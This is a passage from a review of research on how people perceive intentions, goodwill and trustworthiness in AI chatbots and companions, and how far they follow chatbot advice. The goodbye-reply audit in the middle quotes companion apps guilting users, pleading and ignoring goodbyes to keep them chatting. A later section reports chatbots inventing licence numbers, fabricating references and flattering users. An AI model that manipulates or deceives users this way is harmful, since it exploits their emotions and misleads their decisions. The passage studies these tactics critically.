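People can also disclose more when they think they are talking to a human. According to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, 22 adults each talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named "Sam", and disclosed more to "Sam". With so few participants the finding may not hold up, but it is easy to reconcile with the worry about judgement, because the questions about health, work, social life and personal goals were fairly neutral. Someone may want a human listener when talking about her plans for the year but not when admitting how much she drinks.

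## When do people see intentions in an agent, and whose intentions are they?

Suppose Hanna still hopes to run her race and types, "What if I just jog it?" She can probably guess the chatbot's answer before it arrives. Daniel Dennett described three ways to make such a guess. From the physical stance, she would calculate what the hardware does with the billions of numbers that make up the model, which nobody could do by hand. From the design stance, she would go by what the product is built to do. It stores facts about its users, and its makers trained it to be careful about injuries, so it will probably bring up March again. From the intentional stance, she would ask what it wants.

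To take the intentional stance, Hanna first treats the chatbot as rational. She works out what it ought to believe from what she has told it: her knee hurts and took a month to settle last time, and she is looking for a compromise. Then she works out what it ought to want given its job, which is presumably for her to recover. She predicts that it will act on those beliefs to serve that goal, by telling her that jogging a half-marathon is still running one.

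People can predict what an agent will do by treating it as if it had goals, without believing that it has any. A chess player who says that the program "wants" her bishop, for example, may only be predicting its moves. Whether the agent really has goals is a further question, which neither successful predictions nor sincere beliefs would obviously settle.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is really like. Dennett, however, held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than behaving in ways this strategy predicts reliably and in many situations. If the strategy kept working on the chatbot, he would see nothing further to discover about whether the chatbot "really" wanted Hanna to rest. People who think that wanting also requires feelings,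 or goals that nobody else supplied, can accept all the predictions and still disagree with him.

Even with that dispute set aside, it is hard to tell a goal from a habit. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, habit is the likelier explanation. Researchers can run similar checks on a language model by changing its prompt and seeing whether its behaviour changes as it would if the model had the goal. If Hanna's chatbot warned everyone who typed the word "knee" against running, including someone asking for a knee joke, the warning would look like a habit.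 Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think it is difficult at best to find out what current models believe and want, and that there may be no definite answer.

### Useful or misleading language

Describing an agent in terms of goals and beliefs is useful because it is brief and often predicts correctly what the agent will do. Few users know enough about how a model was trained to use the design stance well, and no one can use the physical stance.

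Freire and colleagues describe several ways such talk misleads. Using words like "knows" assumes the understanding that is in dispute. Grammar can mislead too, since "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" treats ChatGPT as a speaker. They cite cognitive scientists who consider it dangerous to credit language models with even part of human knowledge, because doing so hides what the models cannot do. They also report a narrower dispute about whether models mean to communicate anything. Montemayor argued that GPT-3 did not, because it had no goals in talking and could not take part in a shared activity. Attah replied that models may have communicative intentions in a weak sense, because they choose among many possible outputs. Freire and colleagues doubt that having such a choice is enough.

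How much this language misleads people depends on what they infer from it. Thinking "It wants me to rest" helps Hanna predict the chatbot's next reply, but not what happens if she switches off the memory, opens a new chat and asks for a race-day plan. The same chatbot may then write the plan without objecting, whereas a friend who wanted her to rest would object both times. Shanahan and colleagues suggest describing a model's dialogue as role-play. Hanna could then predict the replies of a cautious, kind character without assuming that anyone behind it has the character's goals.

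### Irony from an AI companion

Suppose someone says she ate fried chicken all day and her friend answers, "You eat so healthily!" The friend is either being ironic or not paying attention. Hearing the reply as irony means seeing an intention behind it. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) used such remarks to test whether people see intentions in AI.

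Researchers showed short written exchanges to 59 native Mandarin speakers. They told 30 of them that both speakers were human, and 29 that the replies came from an AI companion developed in the laboratory. In fact, the researchers had scripted everything, and both groups saw the same replies. Each participant read 40 replies that contradicted the preceding statement, 40 that fitted it and 80 neutral exchanges, while electrodes recorded the brain's electrical activity. Afterwards, participants reread the exchanges and explained any replies that did not fit.

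Participants in the AI group attributed about 55 per cent of the contradictory replies to irony and 39 per cent to misunderstanding. Those in the human group attributed about 70 per cent to irony and 15 per cent to misunderstanding. Once participants had decided that a remark was ironic, whether it came from an AI or a human made no difference to whether they found it humorous or sarcastic. Rao and colleagues conclude that people take a partial intentional stance towards AI.

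Their measure may not separate intention from competence, though. A friend who mishears "chicken" as "salad" and offers a compliment still means to be nice. Participants who chose "misunderstanding" for the AI may have thought it meant well but got the facts wrong.

In the recordings, the brain responded more strongly to the key word, such as "healthily", when it was ironic than when it was literal. Between 150 and 300 milliseconds after the word appeared, the difference was 0.21 microvolts for the AI and 0.50 for the human. Researchers associate this early response with noticing that a word doesn't fit. After 450 milliseconds, the difference was 0.35 for the AI and 0.62 for the human. This later response is called the P600, and in studies of irony, researchers associate it with the effort of finding another meaning. A response between the two, associated with surprise, was similar in both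 groups. Rao and colleagues infer that people put less effort into looking for an intended meaning when they think the speaker is an AI.

The signals alone can't establish this. The P600 also responds to grammatical errors, so it isn't specific to intentions. In the AI group, participants who considered AI more sincere or trustworthy had smaller late responses to irony, which Rao and colleagues take to mean that these participants understood it more easily. They therefore interpret a small response as withholding intention when they compare the groups, but as easy understanding when they compare people within the AI group. The participants were also reading other people's conversations, whereas someone whose own companion teases her after weeks of joking might recognize the irony at once.

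### Telling people what an agent wants

People's beliefs about an agent's motives also depend on what they have heard about it. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 310 people talked to a mental health companion for about 30 minutes and decided whether they would recommend it to a friend. The researchers randomly told each participant that the agent cared about their well-being, that it had no motives, or that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. About half the participants in each group talked to an agent based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest to a version of ELIZA.

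According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88 per cent of people told that the agent was caring believed it, as did 79 per cent of those told that it had no motives. Only 44 per cent of those told that it was malicious did. Liu suggested that a warning may make people suspicious in general, including of the warning. The people who were warned also went on to spend half an hour with an agent that had not been changed to behave badly.

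People who saw a caring motive also found the agent more trustworthy, empathetic and effective, and the effects were stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA. Part of the link between perceived motive and trust may reflect how trusting participants already were, since a trusting person is likely both to accept a kind introduction and to give high ratings. But the introductions were assigned at random, and they also changed the ratings.

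The introductions also changed the conversations. People who thought the agent cared wrote more positively, its replies became more positive in turn, and the effect grew as they talked. The opposite happened with people who thought it was manipulative. The agents were identical at the start, but their replies diverged, so some of the higher ratings may reflect replies that really were warmer.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) later tested introductions that described language models in general. They based three videos, each under five minutes, on Dennett's stances. One presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text, another as tools and explained what they are good for, and the third as companions with intentions of their own. The researchers randomly assigned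 470 adults in the United States to watch one of the videos or none, then asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The capacities fell into three groups based on how participants' ratings correlated.

| Group of capacities | After the companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering and reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, including having intentions, beliefs and free will | 2.15 | 1.62 |
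| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The overall effect remained when the researchers excluded five capacities that the video had mentioned, so participants weren't only repeating what they had heard. The machine and tool videos did not clearly change the ratings of mental capacities. Intentions were in the emotional group, which averaged close to the bottom of the scale even after the companion video. Overall, people readily credited language models with memory and reasoning, but not with wanting anything.

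Participants who watched the companion video saw more of a mind in language models but trusted their output less than those who watched the tool video (4.31 versus 4.77). This is compatible with the 2023 experiment, in which people were told that the agent meant well by them. The two studies also measured trust in different things, and a person may look for goodwill in a mental health companion but accuracy in a language model's output.

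Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people and again found that the companion video raised the ratings. Participants also answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta, whose answers were sometimes wrong or self-contradictory. They agreed with Theta about three-quarters of the time whichever video they had watched, but other evidence is needed to show whether seeing a mind in an AI affects how readily people take its advice in general. The machine video made people warier of self-contradictory answers, and those who watched it accepted 57 per cent of them, compared with 62 per cent across all groups.

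### What in a conversation looks intentional

An agent's behaviour alone can suggest a motive. In Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, 22 adults talked over several weeks to Day, a companion the researchers had built with hidden goals for each conversation. In some periods Day kept asking about the same subject, and in others it moved to new ones. Persistence made participants more likely to see an intention, and some felt pushed. When Day announced that it was bored and changed the subject, participants felt it was deliberately taking over, and one said it had "a mind of its own."

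People do both when they want something from a conversation. A program that only answers questions gives users less behavior to explain. However, the researchers switched strategies on fixed dates rather than at random, so participants who saw both strategies had also known Day longer by the time they saw the second.

Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, had language models play the users of an assistant. How much of a mind these simulated users attributed to the assistant depended more on their own character than on the assistant's manner. Nine of the 13 characteristics tested, including anxiety about close relationships, increased this attribution on average. The assistant's social style made almost no difference, and its memory mattered only with some users. Because the users were simulated, the results may reflect how language models write when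 playing an anxious person. They are a reason to run the experiment with people, some of whom might well react to an agent's manner.

### Emotional appeals at goodbye

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their makers have a reason to keep users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations with each of six popular apps, and then say something like "I think I'll log off now".

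In five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies to users' goodbyes used emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced none. The manipulative replies made users feel that they were leaving too soon or hurting the companion, hinted at something they would miss, pressed them to answer, ignored the goodbye, or implied that they needed permission to go.

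The researchers tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 people talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie either said goodbye too or used one of five tactics. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange with an imaginary company's app. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app and how far the company should be liable.

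| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Would stop using the app | Company liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 46 | 58 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43 | 64 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 74 | 76 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 60 | 61 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 | 66 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 70 | 76 |

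All five tactics kept people writing. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five replies, and curiosity explained part of the effect of "one more thing". Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people kept writing. Among 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about 75 per cent of users repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent replied politely. When Jessie pleaded, one user offered the reassurance, "You have been more than enough."

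Participants hardly needed to know Jessie for the "one more thing" reply to work. In a further experiment, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. The experiment doesn't show what the reply would do after a year.

Readers rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. Pleading and physical restraint made them much more likely to want to leave the app, but the promise of one more thing did not, even though it kept people writing the longest. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that a polite tone can hide manipulation. Readers still noticed some, however, so perhaps they recognized the tactic and considered it harmless. The liability ratings are harder to interpret because even the plain goodbye scored 58, which suggests that many participants were giving their view of companion companies in general.

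### The agent, the company or both

The audit of companion apps shows what the apps wrote but not who, if anyone, intended it. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers wrote the tactics into the apps' instructions or the tactics emerged from training. On apps where users create the characters, a clingy goodbye may also come from the character's creator. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about Character.AI, found that people variously held users, the platform's developers and the characters' creators responsible for what a chatbot wrote.

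People can also blame the agent and the company at once. After the experiment with Jessie, some participants complained about the chatbot on Reddit in terms people use for someone's character. They called it "clingy" or "possessive", and one compared it to an ex-girlfriend. The later experiment asked only about the app and the company, so participants who blamed the AI could not say so.

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people 11 situations, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one, and asked who was responsible. When a chatbot claimed professional authority and gave a made-up licence number, 22 participants blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it gave academic references that were probably made up, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Perhaps participants saw the fake licence as a decision to deceive and the fake references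 as a malfunction. Those who saw a reply as deceptive often attributed it to deliberate design, while those who saw it as normal more often held the model or the user responsible.

Other studies suggest that many people attribute an agent's behaviour to the humans behind it. When *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked participants how much control chatbots have over their own actions, about 31 per cent pointed to the humans behind the chatbots. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) analysed reviews complaining of sexual advances by the companion app Replika. Users criticised the company in 21 of these reviews, and many found the flirtatious messages and prompts to buy paid content manipulative.

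Perceived benevolence should depend on whose motive people see behind a chatbot's kindness, since kindness done only for profit doesn't count as benevolence. If Hanna thinks the chatbot itself wants her to recover, she can find it benevolent even if she thinks its maker is greedy. But if she thinks the company uses every kind word to keep her subscribed, the same words become evidence against benevolence, though they may still be good advice about her knee.

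Shi and colleagues' results fit this. Among participants who recognised the manipulation, only 1 of 31 preferred a reply that slipped Amazon links into advice about sleep, but 8 of 25 preferred one that flattered the user about their intelligence. One participant called flattery "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". A shopping link makes the company's interest obvious, while flattery can seem like the chatbot being nice. Flattery is also more pleasant to read, so these results don't prove that the company's motive made the difference.

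At the end of their study, Yun and colleagues showed participants the profiles, memories and conversational goals that had guided Day. Some felt empowered, while others were disenchanted, as if they had seen a puppet's strings. The researchers had written the intention that some participants had sensed in Day.

None of these studies had users rate the agent's goodwill and the company's separately. A direct test would show everyone the same caring message, tell only half of them that the company earns more from longer chats, and then have everyone rate the goodwill of both. If only the company's rating fell, that would mean people can keep trusting a companion while distrusting its owner.

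## Which perceptions lead people to follow an agent's advice?

People often assume that users trust an agent more when it seems more human, and some research supports this. For example, people trust self-driving cars more when the cars have a name, a gender and a voice, even though none of these makes a car drive better.

Giving a self-driving car a name and a voice can change several perceptions at once. A passenger might think the car has better judgement, or that it would be distressed by a crash, and only the first is an obvious reason to let it steer. To find out which perception matters, researchers have to measure separately how far people believe an agent can think and how far they believe it can feel, and then see whether they take its advice.

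### Perceived intelligence and perceived feeling

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) studied how 410 adults in the United States used advice they believed came from ChatGPT. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their own answer. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format.

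Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states. Ten of these related to intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, and ten to experience, such as fear, guilt and happiness. About half gave their ratings before the quiz and the rest afterwards.

On average, participants gave ChatGPT 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. People who rated its intelligence ten points higher took its advice about three more times per 100 disagreements. People who rated its experience higher took its advice slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that an AI with emotions may seem volatile or biased. They also note that feelings might matter more in advice about a relationship than in advice about the population of Colombia.

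The belief that ChatGPT is conscious is harder to interpret, because people who held it tended to credit ChatGPT with both feeling and intelligence. Its correlation with advice-taking was −0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship, which is too weak to distinguish from zero. But the data are about 50 times more likely if there is no correlation than if there is a positive one. This is strong evidence against the idea that people follow ChatGPT's advice because they think it is conscious.

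All these results are correlations. The researchers did not make ChatGPT seem more intelligent to some participants than to others, so enthusiasm for technology, for example, could have raised both the intelligence ratings and the switching. Frequent users of companion apps saw ChatGPT as more conscious and took less of its advice, while frequent users of voice assistants took more of its advice.

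### How much the advice helped

Participants were right 62.7 per cent of the time on their own, and the advice was right 62.5 per cent of the time. They disagreed with the advice on 38.6 per cent of the questions and switched to its answer on 58.3 per cent of those, but their final answers were right only 63.1 per cent of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so either the participant or the advice was right whenever they disagreed. These averages therefore give a rough estimate of what happened in every 100 questions.

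| Per 100 questions | Participant was right at first | Advice was right |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 19.4 | 19.2 |
| Participant switched | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| Participant kept the first answer | 8.3 | 7.7 |

Participants could hardly tell good advice from bad. They switched about 60 per cent of the time when the advice was right and 57 per cent of the time when it was wrong, and switching introduced 11.1 new mistakes for every 11.4 it corrected. Someone who switched only when the advice was right would have scored about 82 per cent.

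Following the advice so often did participants no harm, because it was as accurate as they were. Their accuracy would have been 62.7 per cent if they had never switched to the agent's answer and 62.5 per cent if they had always switched. Their 58.3 per cent reliance on the advice was therefore not clearly too high or too low. To show overreliance, an experiment needs an agent that is less accurate than its users, or one whose quality varies in a way they could notice.

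The quality of the advice varied a little in this study, depending on which earlier participant it came from, but people who received better advice were no more likely to take it. They had little chance to find out how good it was, since the quiz did not give them the right answers. They also switched answers about as often in the second half of the quiz as in the first.

### What people say and what they do

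At the end, participants who considered ChatGPT more conscious reported more trust in its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25), although they hadn't taken more of it. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that people's behaviour doesn't always match the trust they report.

Stated trust did go with advice-taking, with a correlation of 0.41 for trust in general and 0.58 for trust on the quiz itself. If Hanna says she trusts her chatbot about knees, she probably follows its advice about them. But people who saw ChatGPT as conscious reported trusting it more without following its advice more. A survey could accurately measure their higher stated trust and still be a poor guide to whose advice they will take.

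The gap may exist partly because trust is a broad impression of a system, while people decide case by case whether to rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, makes this distinction.

Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI, citing its made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, which the paper attributes partly to social barriers. For example, a student who trusts her professor may still ask a chatbot a basic question because she is too embarrassed to ask him.

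### Warmth and competence

To find out whether a perception causes trust, researchers have to change the agent. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* with 115 people, most of them of student age. Each person had 18 exchanges with a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0 and rated it after every two. For 58 of them, the researchers prompted the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in every combination. For the other 57, they varied cognitive empathy (understanding someone's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing their feelings) in the same way.

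The table shows how much each rating rose, on a seven-point scale, when a quality went from minimal to maximal. The Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, which uses overlapping circles, measured closeness.

| Rating | Competence | Warmth | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2.31 | 0.60 | 0.50 | No clear effect |
| Usefulness | 3.02 | 0.53 | 0.87 | No clear effect |
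| Human-likeness | No clear effect | 1.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Closeness | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, while warmth had a larger effect on human-likeness and closeness. Participants noticed the changes in competence and warmth about equally, so uneven prompts don't explain the difference in trust. The competence prompts raised competence ratings by 2.97 points, and the warmth prompts raised warmth ratings by 2.83. The chatbot's instructions also listed trustworthiness as part of warmth, which should, if anything, have increased warmth's effect on trust.

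Most of the gain in trust came between minimal and medium competence (1.97 of the 2.31 points). Few companies would deliberately release an incompetent chatbot, so the choice between a good chatbot and a slightly better one probably matters much less to users than the table suggests. The more competent chatbot may also have given better answers, in which case people were right to trust it more. But the instructions included confidence as part of competence, and a chatbot can sound confident while giving a bad answer.

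In their abstract, Kadambi and colleagues stress that personal topics, such as relationships, amplified the effects, but their results support this only weakly. Each participant discussed one of four topics, and topic explained little of the variation in ratings. No difference between any two topics remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. When the researchers pooled the topics into two kinds, people found the chatbot more human-like and felt closer to it on personal topics than on biology or history, but they did not trust it more. Some groups were also very small. Only nine people in the empathy half of the study discussed relationships.

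The study measured trust with a single question and did not test whether people followed the chatbot's advice. Two other experiments randomly varied warmth and looked at decisions.

In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the United Kingdom read experts' advice to budget money for risks in a fictional city's flood barrier project. They decided whether to approve that budget, then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated. For some, the assistant praised their questions and used emojis. People noticed the warmth, but it had no detectable effect on their trust or decisions. Whatever the assistant's style, 54 to 60 per cent of those who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. No group heard the same arguments from a person, so participants may have been following the arguments rather than deferring to an AI.

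In the same experiment, people who trusted the assistant's competence more were more likely to follow its advice, but emotional trust was not clearly correlated with following it. Because people answered the trust questions after deciding, some may have rated the assistant highly to justify having followed it. People who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow its advice.

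Warmth had a larger effect in the other experiment. In Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six difficult trivia questions with a chatbot that was right on half of them, and they could also search the web. The warm version of the chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it.

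The paper presents this as an effect on errors specifically, but warmth increased agreement by about as much when the chatbot was right. The increase for correct answers fell just short of statistical significance, as did the increase for all answers together. The simplest reading is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to agree with whatever the chatbot told them, though the evidence for this is still weak. Warmth might matter more in trivia than in the flood experiment because people who have no idea of the answer have less reason to reject a friendly suggestion.

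### More human or more machine-like

Warmth is only one way to make an agent seem human. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) varied several features at once in an experiment with 2,400 people in six countries. The most human-like chatbot had a human name and icon, wrote informally, varied its response speed and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least human-like one had a robot icon and wrote in a neutral, factual style. Participants chatted for a few minutes about everyday subjects such as food.

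People rated the human-like version about 0.4 points more human on a five-point scale, and they wrote more to it. But they did not trust it with more points in a trust game, in which a player decides how many points to give a partner who may or may not give some back. With the six countries combined, the researchers could rule out all but a small difference in the amounts given. Perceived intelligence and competence did not change either, which may be why trust stayed the same. However, a trust game tests faith in the chatbot's goodwill more than in its knowledge, because the player has to judge whether it will share.

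People may not trust an agent more just because it seems to have feelings. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* compared five days of friendly chats with an AI to a period of journaling. People credited technology with much more empathy after the chats, but their trust in chatbots was almost the same (3.30 compared with 3.25).

For some tasks, people prefer advice from a machine. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, had people watch an agent look for a faint striped pattern in visual noise. They told participants that the agent was either a person or a machine, but both performed equally well. Participants thought the machine was more confident, more competent and more trustworthy. In a further experiment, 52 people looked for the pattern themselves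 and could then revise their answers after receiving advice. They switched more often when the advice supposedly came from an algorithm than from a person.

The machine's advantage disappeared when the task was to recognise emotions in faces, perhaps because people don't expect machines to be good at that. To test whether expectations of skill were responsible, Colombatto and Fleming first showed people two artificial agents, one more accurate than the other. When the two later performed equally well, people still considered the one that had been more accurate to be more confident, competent and trustworthy. Unlike the correlations from the population quiz, this result is direct evidence that believing an agent is skilled makes people see it as more trustworthy, but the experiment did not measure whether they took its advice.

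These results are compatible with the finding that people are more polite and sociable towards a partner they believe is human, because people can value someone's advice without caring about their feelings. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, similarly found that people's practical behaviour towards agents can resemble their behaviour towards humans, although they show agents less moral concern and see them less as social beings.

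Human-like features can still increase reliance if they make an agent seem more competent, as speech appears to do.

### Do people trust chatbots too quickly?

In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue that people often trust chatbots more, and more quickly, than they trust industrial automation, and that this trust is less well calibrated. Factory operators train on a system, learn what it can and can't do, and watch how reliably it works. Chatbot users usually get no training, and the chatbot immediately gives fluent answers on matters that people used to discuss with each other. Gulati and Oliver think users then rely on mental shortcuts. Users see a chatbot as an authority because it sounds knowledgeable, assume it is accurate because it is polite and writes well, and believe it understands or cares because its manner is human-like.

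Their paper presents an argument and no new data. None of the experiments above compared a chatbot with industrial machinery, so they can't show whether trust in chatbots is higher. Trained operators also misjudge how far to trust a machine, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did with their navigation system. Making a chatbot seem more human did not reliably make people trust it, which counts against the part of the argument about human-like manners. The part about fluency fits the evidence better, because fluent writing could make a chatbot seem competent, and perceived competence does matter.

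*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on speed and calibration. In four experiments, participants answered questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and could change their answers. The researchers randomly decided whether the adviser's record would be good or bad.

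| How often the language model persuaded people | It had been right | It had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| They learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| They did not | 38% | 48% |

People relied on the model heavily from the start and became warier only when they saw that it had been wrong. This supports the claim that trust in chatbots forms quickly. People learned to tell a good adviser from a bad one within a few conversations if they got feedback, but not without it, where the gap between 38 and 48 per cent is small enough to be chance. Users may therefore misjudge how far to trust chatbots more because they seldom find out whether an answer was right than because chatbots are socially charming.

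Conversation does seem to make advice more persuasive. Talking with the model persuaded people more than a bare statement of its answer did, and flattery was the persuasive strategy most often associated with success. In the experiment comparing language models with human advisers, people followed the models' advice 83 per cent of the time and the humans' advice 65 per cent. The models may have argued better, so this does not show that people prefer AI advice as such.

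Users could make up for the lack of feedback by checking answers elsewhere, but many don't. In the trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 82 people visited other websites on all six questions and 63 did so on none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked. Those who trusted chatbots more agreed with it more often whether it was right or wrong, so their trust helped them on the half of the questions the chatbot answered correctly and hurt them on the rest.

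People can sometimes tell good advice from bad. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from chatbots, participants rated their trust in inaccurate advice about two points lower than their trust in accurate advice, perhaps because they knew enough about health to recognise some of the errors. Users who don't know the subject may look for contradictions instead. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people more readily noticed whether a language model's answers were consistent than whether they were correct. Hanna could notice if her chatbot recommended two weeks of rest on Monday and six on Tuesday, but if it recommended six both times and her knee healed, she wouldn't know whether two would have been enough.

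## How do the setting, the user and the agent's adaptation change these perceptions?

Hanna may want her chatbot to be brisk when she asks how long a ligament takes to heal, and kind when she has had a bad week. Another user might always want one or the other. A chatbot with memory also changes as it accumulates information about her over repeated conversations. Most experiments on advice leave out these differences because they give participants one kind of task with an agent that has no information about them.

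### Customers, patients, searchers and companions

*Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (Cox, Lee and Ooi, 2023) describes an experiment in which Ng and colleagues showed people two imaginary financial chatbots, one human-like and one factual. The human-like chatbot gave a stronger sense of social presence, but people were more willing to share information with the factual one. Because the services were imaginary, participants weren't risking any real information.

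In health settings, people sometimes disclose less to a more human partner and sometimes more. Cox and colleagues cite one experiment in which people were less open with a chatbot that had given more relevant replies during earlier small talk. In another, people were more willing to admit embarrassing sexual behaviour to a human than to a chatbot. Fear of being judged would explain the first result but not the second. Perhaps people put up with embarrassment when they think the listener can help.

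When people want information, perceived intelligence seems to matter most. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an assistant built into a platform, which displayed either one function or three, with or without a short rationale. Displaying three functions made the assistant seem more versatile but had no other clear effect, including on trust. Participants who thought it more intelligent rated its ability, integrity and benevolence higher. Among people who thought it equally intelligent, those who saw it as more human-like rated its benevolence higher, but not reliably its ability or integrity. Participants gave all these ratings at the same time, so a generally favourable impression could explain part of the correlations.

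People who use companion apps describe something closer to a relationship. In interviews for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), many said they had told their companion more over time, and several linked this to its memory, emotional tone and constant presence. One contrasted their companion with ChatGPT, "the very intelligent box that I put information into". But people who want a relationship choose companion apps, so the app may not have caused the difference. To isolate the effect of the setting, researchers have to give the same people the same agent and change only the task.

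### Sliders for an agent's personality

Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *From Fixed to Flexible*. They had 60 people talk to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 and set its personality with eight sliders for decency, profoundness, vibrancy, engagement, serviceability (roughly, helpfulness), subservience, neuroticism and instability. Participants set all eight sliders before each conversation and could change one after each of the six exchanges.

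Each person had three conversations. In the "informational" one, they were overwhelmed by a project deadline. In the "emotional" one, they had dreamed that a giant talking sandwich was chasing them through their old school. In the "appraisal" one, they were leading a team with an idle member and wanted help judging how to handle it.

| Conversation | Commonest final personality | Commonest way of adjusting it |
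|---|---|---|
| Informational | High on helpfulness, decency, engagement, vibrancy and profoundness (47%); high on helpfulness only (38%) | Experimenting, often turning traits up (63%) |
| Emotional | High on helpfulness, profoundness, engagement and decency (58%) | Going back and forth, for example starting high and scaling back (63%) |
| Appraisal | High on helpfulness and decency (58%) | Leaving the settings mostly alone (48%) |

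Nearly everyone wanted a helpful chatbot. For the nightmare task, people usually wanted it to be profound and engaging too, while for the deadline task many wanted little besides help. The deadline task served as the informational one, but it asked people to talk through a stressful week, which many would count as emotional support. The contrast might have been sharper if the task had been a request for information.

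Participants' average trust was 3.57 out of 5 before the conversations and 3.85 afterwards, but the first figure is their trust in AI in general and the second is their trust in this particular chatbot. People might well rate a chatbot they have just enjoyed using above AI in general, even if it had no sliders, and the study had no group without sliders for comparison. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues also measured trust in the chatbot only once, after all three conversations. The study therefore shows that people want the chatbot's manner to vary with the task, but not that their trust depends on the task.

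Five participants likened the chatbot to a close friend even though they had chosen its manner themselves, so some people can evidently still enjoy a chatbot's kindness when they know where it came from.

### Teenagers and a chatbot that says it cares

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) studied 284 pairs in the United States, each made up of a parent and a child aged 11 to 15. Each person read two conversations in which a student complained to a chatbot that classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. Both chatbots were supportive and encouraged the student to talk to the group. One had a relational style and said things like "I've got your back no matter what happens." The other had a transparent style, which was more informational and pointed out that AI has no feelings.

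The adolescents rated both chatbots from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
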